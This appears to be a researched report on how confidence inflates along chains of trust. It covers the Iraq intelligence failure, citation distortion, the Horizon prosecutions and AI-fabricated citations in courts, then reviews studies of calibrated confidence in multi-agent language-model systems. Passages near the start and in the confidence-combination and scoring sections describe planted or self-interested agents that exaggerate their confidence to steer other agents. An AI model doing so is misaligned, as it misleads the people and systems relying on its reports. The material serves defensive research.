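Most of the language models were small, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The results on Qwen3-32B suggest that larger models are not automatically safer, and susceptibility varies in ways that size doesn't explain. In the number game, the insider had no effect on agents running Gemma-3-12B, which is only slightly larger than the model the insider defeated.

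None of the eight studies measured what happened to a person at the end of the chain. Obadinma and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI system when it reported high confidence, and other work in which a few confidently wrong answers damaged users' trust. Loss of trust could limit the harm from an attack, but only if people find out that the answers were wrong. In the insurance example, nobody finds out, because the wrong decisions with raised confidence never reach the reviewer.

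## Documented failures in intelligence, science, courts and public services

After a real failure, investigators can trace a false claim to the people who acted on it, because they question those people and read what they sent each other. They have reconstructed chains that helped start a war, sent innocent people to prison and delayed a murder appeal.

### Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme. For its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence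 compared the estimate with the evidence the agencies had at the time. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the committee concluded that these judgements overstated the raw reporting or weren't supported by it.

One cause was what the committee called layering. In some cases, analysts built an assessment on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty of those judgements. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts think it 80% likely that a factory makes a certain chemical. If it does, they think it 80% likely that the chemical is for weapons, and if it is, 80% likely that the army has already filled shells with it. The probability that all three hold is

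0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

An analyst who treats the first two judgements as settled will report 80%. He hasn't exaggerated his own step, so a colleague who checks only that step will find nothing wrong.

Layering does the most harm when the bottom layer is weak. The agencies believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons mainly because of a story that one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany code-named Curveball, had made up. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his account to the human-intelligence service of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. That service sent almost a hundred reports based on it to analysts across the government, and the analysts' conclusions went into the estimate.

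The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush appointed to investigate the failure, reported in 2005 that the defence service had not tried to establish whether Curveball was reliable. An official there told the commission that the service saw itself as a conduit, with no responsibility for vetting him. Analysts, however, received official reports from a service whose job was handling human sources. The commission found that signs of trouble had appeared well before October 2002 and that analysts had discounted them. It said they should have been more sceptical and passed that scepticism on. After the invasion, investigators could check Curveball's story against records and witnesses in Iraq, and they showed it was false.

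More doubt disappeared between the agencies and the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, compared official statements with the findings behind them. United Nations inspectors had reported that Iraq couldn't account for some material used to grow bacteria and that, if Iraq had used it, the material could have produced about three times as much anthrax as Iraq admitted to. In a speech in October 2002, the president said the inspectors had concluded that Iraq "had likely produced two to four times that amount", and he called this a massive stockpile. The quantity barely changed, but the president left out the inspectors' "if" and replaced "could have" with "had likely", which turned an estimate of what was possible into a claim about what was probable. This is a clear example of certainty inflation because the original wording survives and nobody cited new evidence for the change.

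The reason the doubt disappeared is less clear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the abrupt shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggests, but does not prove, undue influence on the agencies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, read the Senate report as offering no evidence of political influence on the analysis. The presidential commission could not settle the matter because, it said, it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the assessments (quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). Errors inside the agencies are therefore much better documented than what politicians did with their reports, and someone who reads only the official inquiries could easily conclude that most of the inflation happened among the analysts.

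### A hypothesis that became a fact

Scientists also build on work they haven't repeated, and they pass it on through citations. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a disease that gradually weakens the muscles, through the medical literature. The belief was that patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then damages them. Greenberg mapped the citations among the English-language papers on the subject in PubMed, a large index of medical research. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations that addressed the belief.

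Those citations formed 220,553 paths supporting the belief, where a path is a series of citations leading from one paper back to another. A number that large can come from very little evidence. Suppose one paper reports an experiment and ten reviews cite it. Ten later reviews each cite all ten of the first group, and ten newer ones each cite all ten of the second. A reader who starts from the newest reviews can reach the experiment by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 routes, and a reader who treats each route as separate support counts the same experiment 1,000 times.

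*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the evidence on a type of lung surgery, quotes Greenberg's account of how a belief gained authority. Authors tended not to cite papers that contradicted or weakened it. Papers with no data on the question repeated it, which made the supporting literature much larger. Some authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it. For example, a paper may propose that a protein "might contribute" to muscle damage. A later paper cites the proposal and says the protein "has been implicated" in the damage, and a third cites the second and says the protein "damages muscle". Both later claims look supported because they have references, but nobody has done an experiment since the original proposal.

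The missing check was to compare each cited paper with the sentence that cited it. Journal reviewers seldom have time to do this for every reference, and readers may assume that they did. Greenberg exposed the pattern by reading the whole network of papers, which few people would do for one claim about one disease. He worked on the disease himself and had to judge which papers weakened the belief, so another reader might have classified some differently.

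The review of lung surgery found a similar pattern in 51 follow-up studies of patients who had tumours removed after bowel cancer spread to their lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning whether the operation worked received only two citations in a network of 72 papers. Other researchers may have ignored the article because it was weak, but a surgeon who learned about the operation from these studies would have seen little sign that anyone doubted it.

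For other fields, the typical size of such a bias matters more than whether it exists. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers that reported harm were 1.5 times as likely to receive citations as papers that didn't, though a few heavily cited papers strongly influenced the results. If the two kinds were equally common, 60% of citations would go to papers reporting harm, a mild distortion. It could grow if each generation of authors read only what the previous one cited and had the same bias. The odds would rise by a factor of 1.5 each time, and after five generations 88% of citations would go to papers reporting harm. Real authors can search the literature themselves, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

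Citations can also fail one at a time. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a check of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all. If a claim passes through five citations, each with an independent 7.2% chance of such a failure, the chance that at least one link is broken is

1 − 0.928⁵ ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

In another 11.1%, the article could also have meant something else, sometimes the opposite. A reader who checks one link at random will usually find it sound.

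### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Iraq and in Greenberg's network, people trusted a claim because of who had passed it on, whereas English law directed courts to trust computers. From 1999 the British Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, were usually liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded repayment or brought its own prosecution, without going through the police or the public prosecutor. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer system that turned out to be faulty.

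Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer document as evidence to prove that the computer had been operating properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted the rule repealed, because prosecutions could fail on what it saw as technicalities. The Law Commission, an official body that advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

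The presumption that Horizon was reliable completed a chain of trust from supplier to prosecutor to court. Fujitsu, the supplier, kept records of known faults in the system. The Post Office, as prosecutor, told courts that Horizon was reliable, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the presumption freed it from having to prove this. As a safeguard, the law allowed a subpostmaster to challenge the software, but she had to produce evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in records she had never seen and might not know existed.

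Suppose, to use invented figures, that out of 10,000 branches, 40 have a thief and 60 have a software fault that produces the same kind of shortfall. The subpostmaster is innocent in 60% of these cases, but a court that presumes the software works will see strong evidence of theft in all 100. If an update doubles the number of faults, there will be 160 shortfalls, 120 of them false, and the prosecutor may think that theft has become more common. No single trial reveals the mistake. A sudden rise in apparent theft among people with clean records would be a reason to suspect the software, but only someone who could see all the cases together would notice it. In reality, the Post Office and Fujitsu were in the best position to do so.

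A civil case by 555 subpostmasters broke the chain. They obtained Fujitsu's fault records, and in 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning around 900 convictions.

Lawyers and officials disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the presumption. *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a Ministry of Justice press release from January 2025, accepts that Horizon showed the presumption's limits. But it attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption can stop people from misleading a court. That is true, but the presumption allowed prosecutors who knew of faults to win by saying nothing about them. If prosecutors had needed to prove that the system worked, someone would have had to say so on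 oath and answer questions, which would have made concealment riskier.

Restoring section 69 would not be enough either. The Post Office also prosecuted people using evidence from Capture, an accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s, when section 69 still applied. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has sent three convictions from before Horizon to the Court of Appeal, two of them based on Capture, and is reviewing around 30 more. In 2026 the Post Office confirmed that it would contest all three, although its chairman had told MPs that such convictions should be overturned by legislation. If the appeals succeed, that will suggest that courts accepted faulty computer evidence even when someone had to formally vouch for the computer.

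Reform has stalled at consultation. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views for 12 weeks from 21 January 2025. In September 2026, the government's page still described it as a closed call for evidence, the label it uses before it publishes an outcome. The Ministry of Justice worries that proving every device reliable would slow down trials, since a fraud case may involve thousands of digital documents. It has suggested treating text messages differently from evidence generated by software.

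In its response, the research project Probable Futures proposed going further by requiring prosecutors to show that software-generated evidence was reliable. Complex probabilistic systems would get more scrutiny than semi-automated ones, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules would get the least. These tiers suit a breath-testing device and a face-recognition program well. Horizon is harder to place, because it followed fixed rules but was large, opaque and controlled by the organisation that brought the charges. Reformers who concentrate on AI could easily leave ordinary accounting software with too little scrutiny.

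### Invented cases in court orders

Courts also rely on lawyers, who increasingly rely on language models. A model asked for legal authorities may produce a realistic name, date and volume number for a case that doesn't exist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many US state courts often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the court's order. If the judge signs a draft that cites an invented case, the citation then carries the court's authority.

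In a Georgia divorce case, a woman asked the trial court to reopen the proceedings because her husband had announced them in a newspaper instead of making a proper effort to find her. The husband's lawyer opposed the request and cited two cases that didn't exist. The judge rejected the request in an order that cited the same two cases and that the lawyer appears to have drafted. On appeal, the wife pointed out that the cases were fictitious. The lawyer didn't respond to this point and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant, including one supporting the lawyer's own claim for legal fees.

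In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Judge Watkins, writing for Georgia's Court of Appeals, set aside the order because it relied on invented cases and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court could only speculate that AI had produced the brief, and it made no finding on who had put the invented cases into the order.

The appeal nearly failed because of another presumption. The wife hadn't supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial court followed the law. The court decided that two non-existent cases were enough to rebut this presumption. The rule saves appeal courts a lot of work and is probably right most of the time, but it can also protect a signed order from scrutiny even if the judge checked none of the citations. The defect would have been harder to spot if the lawyer had misdescribed real cases instead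 of citing invented ones.

In 2026 the same thing happened in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI software to write the state's arguments against her and then a proposed order rejecting her request, and didn't check the citations. The trial court issued an order that largely used the prosecutor's wording and included at least nine citations to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point. When the Supreme Court of Georgia asked about them at a hearing, the prosecutor said she didn't believe they had been in her draft. A week after the court demanded a written explanation, she acknowledged using the software and identified 12 more bad citations in her earlier filings.

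In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Justice Land (2026) wrote for a majority that suspended the prosecutor from practising before the court for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side's lawyers. Two justices dissented from the criticism of the district attorney's office. They argued that the district attorney must be able to rely on her staff to work ethically, and that she had already disciplined the prosecutor and promised new procedures. No office could function without that kind of reliance. But an honest colleague may still not have verified a machine's output, and the majority was right to treat verification as the office's responsibility.

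The error further delayed Payne's appeal, which had still not been decided on its merits. The Supreme Court also urged trial judges to review proposed orders keeping in mind that AI may have helped write them. About a month later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia's Court of Appeals dealt with another order drafted by a party's lawyer and called such errors "regrettable" (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*).

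### Errors from inside the judge's office

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had used AI to prepare. In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT to do research for Judge Julien Neals, and the resulting order contained quotations that didn't appear in the cases cited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI*. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to draft an order blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools. Both judges said the rulings had skipped their offices' usual review, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

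Besides a bad citation, Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, cited statements from four people who don't appear in the record, and attributed to the state law four phrases that aren't in it. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. In a letter about the incident, Wingate (2025) said that an early draft had reached the public docket by mistake and blamed a lapse in human oversight. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and attach a printed copy of each cited case.

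The replacement order was also wrong. It still cited a case that doesn't exist, which the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned in July 2025, as Robinson (2026) recounts in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. On 22 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out Wingate's later ruling in the DEI case, partly for legal errors unrelated to AI, and ordered a different judge to take over. Correcting only the errors somebody has complained about leaves the others in place, and readers may trust the new version more because it appears to have been checked.

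Wingate had also removed the original order from public view. He said he feared that people would cite it in future cases, which is a real danger with a signed court document. But removing it also hid the evidence of what had gone wrong. The appeals court said it was lucky to have a copy. It had one only because the state's lawyers had attached it to a later filing. The state had asked Wingate to restore the original and mark it as superseded, which would have warned people not to rely on it and preserved the record of where it came from.

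Some lawyers notice invented material but ask the same kind of tool to fix it. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented their source, and in May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The clerk had caught the problem, but the lawyer treated the findings as a list of errors to fix rather than a reason to check the whole document.

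### Reports that governments pay for

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist, including one attributed to a scholar whose work he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to repay part of the fee. It disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work, but did not say that the model had caused the errors.

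The government department published the report before anyone pointed out the error, so it presumably relied on Deloitte to check its own sources. Rudge, who had no formal role, caught the error because he knew the field. Similarly, AI agents are better at correcting claims they can compare with their existing knowledge.

After the correction, the department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. This may well be true, since much of the report described the computer system itself. But if removing the false references changed none of the conclusions, those references had never supported them and had only made the report look better researched than it was.

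### How far the cases can be trusted as evidence

Nobody knows how often courts and governments act on invented sources. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court documents with AI errors, and by 2026 it contained 1,600 examples from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States. He relies on people sending him cases, so the US share may partly reflect where people look. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it doesn't systematically track such incidents nationally. Even with a complete list of errors, calculating an error rate would require a count of the documents that lawyers had prepared with AI and checked properly.

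The bias runs in both directions. Failures that became scandals are probably worse than average, but they are also the ones that somebody eventually checked. The invented precedents in the Georgia divorce were discovered because the wife appealed and challenged them. If nobody appeals an order, an invented precedent in it may never be discovered.

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were, and makes analysts who discounted them look more careless. The presidential commission observed that the early signs about Curveball pointed more to unstable behaviour than to dishonesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 200 informants are fabricators, and that 10 of the fabricators and 45 of the honest informants behave erratically. Only 10 of the 55 erratic informants, or 18%, are then fabricators, so an analyst who kept believing an erratic source would usually be right. The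 commission's harshest criticism is still justified, because even a 10% risk of fabrication would be reason enough to vet a man on whom so much depended, before he showed any instability.

Deceit is harder to separate from misplaced trust. Curveball lied, and the Ministry of Justice says failures to disclose evidence in the Horizon cases were deliberate. A judge may trust prosecutors as much as their record warrants and still be misled by a dishonest one. Institutions can also have reasons not to look for faults. The Post Office stood to recover money from subpostmasters, and if it had found serious faults in Horizon, it would have had to admit them in a system its whole business used.

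The invented citations are the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in minutes. In Greenberg's network, anyone with access to a medical library could read the cited papers, and authors could have passed on the belief in good faith. Horizon supports the narrower conclusion that once a court presumes a source is reliable, people who know its faults have less need to lie about them because they can keep quiet.

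## Tests of ways to keep confidence accurate along a chain

In many of the court and government failures, people later in the chain could not see how well anyone before them had checked a claim. Some remedies attach a probability to each answer, and others reward agents for reporting that probability honestly. Still others make people think before they see advice, or standardize the words reports use to express doubt.

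### Sending a probability with each answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent researches the first half of a question and hands its answer to a second agent. Half of its answers are 90% likely to be right and half are 30% likely, so 60% are right overall. The second agent can accept an answer or look it up again, which gives a right answer 75% of the time. If all the answers look alike, its best policy is to look up every one, and 75% end up right. If each answer comes with an accurate probability, it can accept the 90% ones and look up only the others. The share of right answers is then

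0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825, or 82.5%,

for half the work. But if the first agent attaches 90% to everything and the second believes it, nobody looks anything up and only 60% are right.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to make handoffs like this. Each agent writes an answer, then a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and then chooses between a marker for high confidence and one for low. The number it passes on is

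$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

where $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the scores that the model computes internally for the two markers. Training rewards right answers and separately pushes $c$ towards 1 when the answer was right and towards 0 when it was wrong.

The researchers train the upstream agent first and then freeze it, so that the downstream agent learns from real reports, including bad ones. To teach the downstream agent to use the number, they recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word if the number had been hidden. They then give more weight in training to the words whose probability changes most.

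The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the research tasks, agents looked up facts on Wikipedia. The last two columns show results for the fully trained system when the researchers hid the upstream confidence or replaced it with a random number.

| Task | One agent | Several agents, no confidence passed | Confidence passed | Confidence hidden | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
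| Research, one handoff | 50.5 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 49.3 |
| Research, two reports combined | 50.5 | 54.8 | 61.5 | 55.0 | 54.8 |
| Reviewing a logic answer | 71.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 73.9 |
| Reviewing a maths answer | 72.8 | 72.9 | 78.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

A handoff without a confidence score did worse than a single agent, and hiding the score removed most of the gain from passing it. A reviewer of maths answers barely needed the score, because it could follow the argument itself, but a random score lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points. A false signal can therefore do more harm than none. Fan and colleagues also infer this from a version trained without the calibration step, but the random scores are better evidence, because that version omitted the step only for the downstream agent, which still received scores as accurate as before.

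The researchers also ran the agents on longer chains than they had trained for. With three handoffs, 20.2% of answers were right, compared with 17.2% for agents that passed no confidence. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.17, compared with 0.67 for the other agents, but giving every answer a 20% probability would have scored 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). The agents' probabilities had therefore become inaccurate, and were probably too high, though they still ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time.

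Knowing which answers are doubtful is useful only if someone can improve them. When the system repeated its research on the least confident fifth of its answers, accuracy rose by just 0.7 points. The method also needs training questions with known answers. Every agent in these tests came from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

### Combining two agents' confidence

When two agents answer the same question, someone has to turn their separate confidences into one. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had each agent answer alone, read the other's reasoning and answer again. An agent's second answer replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a set threshold. If the two surviving answers agree, and the evidence behind them is independent, the combined confidence is

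$$\frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 c_2 + (1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

Two agents that are each 80% sure would then be 94% sure together. That figure is too high if the agents partly repeat each other, so the method multiplies the combined log odds by a discount $w$. At $w = 0.5$ the result is 80%, as if the second agent had only copied the first.

Across 30 pairs of models, two ways of measuring confidence and two versions of the method, the best-fitting discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. At that value, the two agents are together 86% sure, and their agreement provides as much evidence as 1.3 independent agents would. The discount cut the average calibration error from 10.0 to 5.5 points for confidence taken from the models' internal probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 for confidence stated in words. It did not change the chosen answers, which scored from about 1 point lower to 3 points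 higher than the best single agent's on a standard measure of accuracy, depending on the task.

Like the counterfactual correction for votes, this method needs past questions with known answers. It also treats a rise in confidence as a sign that the discussion helped, although Pitre and colleagues found that confidence also rises in discussions that end in a wrong answer. Fitting the thresholds to past results may correct for this on similar questions.

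An agent that exaggerates its confidence can easily exploit the formula. When agents disagree, the method picks the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other agent's log odds from that agent's own. If an honest agent is 60% sure and a planted one claims 99%, the system adopts the planted answer with 94% confidence. Elahi and colleagues rescale each agent's confidence using its past record. This would expose a habitual exaggerator, but not one that had behaved well until then.

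### Confidence in a plan

An agent can also be too sure that a plan will work. For example, it may plan to find a company's founding date on the company's website, carry out every search correctly, and never find the date because the site doesn't list it. Because no step fails, the agents downstream get no warning.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, tried to catch such plans before anyone carries them out. A planner proposes nine next steps. Three agents with different memories of the task score each one from 1 to 5 and predict how the others would score it. The system picks the plan with the highest average of

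$$\log(\text{own score}) - \log(\text{average predicted score of the others})$$

If this choice differs from the planner's favourite, an agent writes a warning into the planner's memory for later rounds.

The rule favours plans that the agents like more than they expect the others to, although the researchers describe it as choosing plans whose scores stay stable from one agent to another. If every agent gives a plan 5 and expects the others to give it 5, the plan scores 0. If every agent gives another plan 4 and expects the others to give it 2, that plan scores 0.69 and is chosen over the first. This gap between the agents' own ratings and the ratings they expect may be a useful sign of private knowledge, but it doesn't measure agreement.

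Average accuracy across six sets of questions rose from 36.5% to 46.3%. A simpler remedy, going back to an earlier step and planning again, reached 41.6%. Without the warnings, the selection rule lowered accuracy on two of the four sets on which the researchers tested it separately, made no difference on another, and raised it by less than a percentage point on the fourth. When the researchers kept the warnings but replaced the rule with plain averages of the scores, accuracy on those four sets averaged 42.7%, compared with 46.5% for the full method.

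Wang and colleagues measured whether tasks succeeded, not whether the agents' confidence in their plans matched how often those plans worked. The method might help mainly because the agents consider more plans and keep a record of bad ones, and the largest gain did come from proposing three plans instead of one. The method also adds six scoring calls to every round.

### Paying for honest reports

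All these methods assume that an agent reports the confidence it has. A proper scoring rule gives it a reason to. Under such a rule, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. The Brier score is one example. An agent that is 60% sure and reports 60% expects a penalty of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If it reports 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.33, and if it reports 50%, to 0.25. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, the same agent's expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% but only 0.40 for reporting 100%, so it would learn to claim certainty.

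Even the Brier score fails to keep reported confidence honest when a higher report can also get an agent selected, because a small exaggeration barely worsens the agent's expected score. Zhou and colleagues designed a payment that removes this incentive to exaggerate. It subtracts whatever the agent gains from selection. It then credits a selected agent if its contribution proves useful, subtracts the expected value of the contribution it displaced, and adds the Brier score.

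Suppose there is one place, a useful contribution is worth 1 point, and a rival reports 70%. An agent that is only 60% sure could win by reporting 71%. Its expected credit would be 0.6 points and its charge would be 0.7, so it would lose 0.1 points on average, plus a small Brier penalty. An agent that is 80% sure would win with an honest report and could expect to gain 0.1 points from winning.

Someone has to check which contributions were useful. To save work, the platform audits a random selection and scales up the payments for those it audits, so that the average payment stays the same. With one contribution in ten audited, payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full audits, and in just over half of rounds nobody was audited. This wouldn't matter to a risk-neutral agent, but an agent that learns from its payments would get a very noisy signal.

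When agents had a tool that showed the expected payoff of each report, 0.8% of eligible agents exaggerated enough to pass the cutoff under the full scheme, compared with 75.3% under the Brier score alone. A simpler version, which cancels the gain from selection and adds the Brier score but leaves out the credit and the charge, did almost as well at 2.1%. It also selected the same agents as honest reports would have in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for the full scheme. The full scheme held up better when the platform misjudged the value of selection by 5%, but it still chose the right agents only 46.5% of the time.

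The proof of honesty assumes that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent, that agents care only about the current round, and that their contributions are already fixed. It doesn't cover agents that collude or that gain something outside the system, such as an agent that earns its company advertising money whenever a coordinator picks it.

Honest reports can also be badly wrong. Reports under the full scheme had a Brier score of 0.403, worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always saying 50%. When the agents discussed their estimates before reporting, the Brier score of their beliefs improved from 0.414 to 0.198. But selecting on these better-calibrated beliefs gave worse search results, with a quality score of 0.364 instead of 0.453. A coordinator needs to know which contributions are best, and better calibration doesn't guarantee that it will.

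### Deciding before seeing the advice

Payments of this kind don't help a person who accepts advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt this habit. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures.

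Some participants saw the system's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the system was unsure. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers first analysed these three forcing designs as one group, then compared them and found no reliable differences between them.

| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
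|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Pictures the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the system was wrong, though people did better still without any advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy when the system was right. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, participants who saw it at once must have been right on about 72% of the pictures with correct advice, and those in the forcing designs on about 67%. On these figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only if more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. With a system that errs 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The estimate is rough because the five-point loss could be partly chance. An organisation might accept the loss anyway if following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

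The waiting design added 30 seconds to every decision, in a study that took 15 minutes on average. Buçinca and colleagues didn't measure how much time the other designs added. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), and people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A firm that chose its software by user ratings might therefore pick the design that protects users least from the system's mistakes.

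The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and the replacement right on the misjudged pictures rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

An AI system's misleading confidence score can mislead people even when they choose their own answer first. Li and colleagues had everyone name the city in a photograph before seeing the system's answer, and the system's overconfidence still removed much of the benefit of its advice. A first answer gives people something to compare the advice with, but they still have to judge which answer is better.

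### Standard words for doubt

Reports passed along a chain usually express probability in words rather than numbers. The US standard for intelligence analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, dates from 2007, after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Its 2015 version assigns a fixed percentage range to each of seven levels of probability. For instance, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

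The directive also separates the probability of an event from what it calls confidence, the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts must not put both in the same sentence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that is excellent. A match between two unknown teams may also be rated 50%, but only because nobody knows anything about them. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell that one good report would change the second figure.

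Fixed terms make layering easier to see, but don't prevent it. For example, if a conclusion depends on three judgements that are each 70% likely given the ones before, each judgement is "likely", but the conclusion is "unlikely" because its probability is only 34%.

Readers also have to understand the words as the writer meant them. Earlier research summarised in Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found that people interpret the same probability words very differently, and that experts and the public often disagree about them. The same paper describes a case in which people confused probability with strength of evidence. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category is based on how sure the agency is that something can cause cancer, but many people took it as a measure of how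 much cancer the meat causes and were alarmed.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether language models could choose such words. Nine models read sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods, then picked one of seven terms for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the forecast's uncertainty. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently stronger words go with larger numbers. For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and most of the others scored much lower. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to lie in choosing the word.

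The result for uncertainty looks worse than it is, because even the vaguest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and a writer could reasonably describe all of them as "somewhat certain". The score penalises models that don't use the whole list. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57. The experiment tested how models write descriptions but had nobody read them, so it doesn't show what a reader would have understood.

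### Several links, people and attackers

The earlier failures, from Iraq to Horizon, occurred in chains with several links that included people, and often someone with a reason to mislead. The table compares those conditions with the conditions in the tests. It includes two remedies that were tested under attack: the layer that records each claim's origin and the adversarial training of debating agents.

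| Remedy | Links tested | People in the chain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated handoff | Up to three handoffs | No | Random numbers only |
| Combined confidence | Two agents, one exchange | No | No |
| Plan selection | Three agents, up to ten rounds | No | No |
| Audited scoring | One selection among six agents | No | Agents that gain by exaggerating, without collusion |
| Forced reflection | One person, one adviser | Yes | No |
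| Standard terms | One model describing one forecast | No | No |
| Record of origin | Three or four agents | No | Yes, but attackers didn't adapt |
| Adversarial training | Four agents in debate | No | Yes, but the attacker didn't retrain |

No remedy met all three conditions, and a remedy that works under one may not work under the others. A downstream agent can learn over thousands of examples how much to rely on a confidence score, but a person who receives the same score has no such training and may adopt it as a measure of their own ability, as people did in the income-prediction experiment.

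### When a second reviewer helps

The commonest remedy is another reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, independently of each other, 4% get past both. But suppose, with invented figures, that one error in ten is of a kind that neither can see, perhaps because both consult the same faulty database, and that each misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but the share that gets past both is

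0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111, or 11%.

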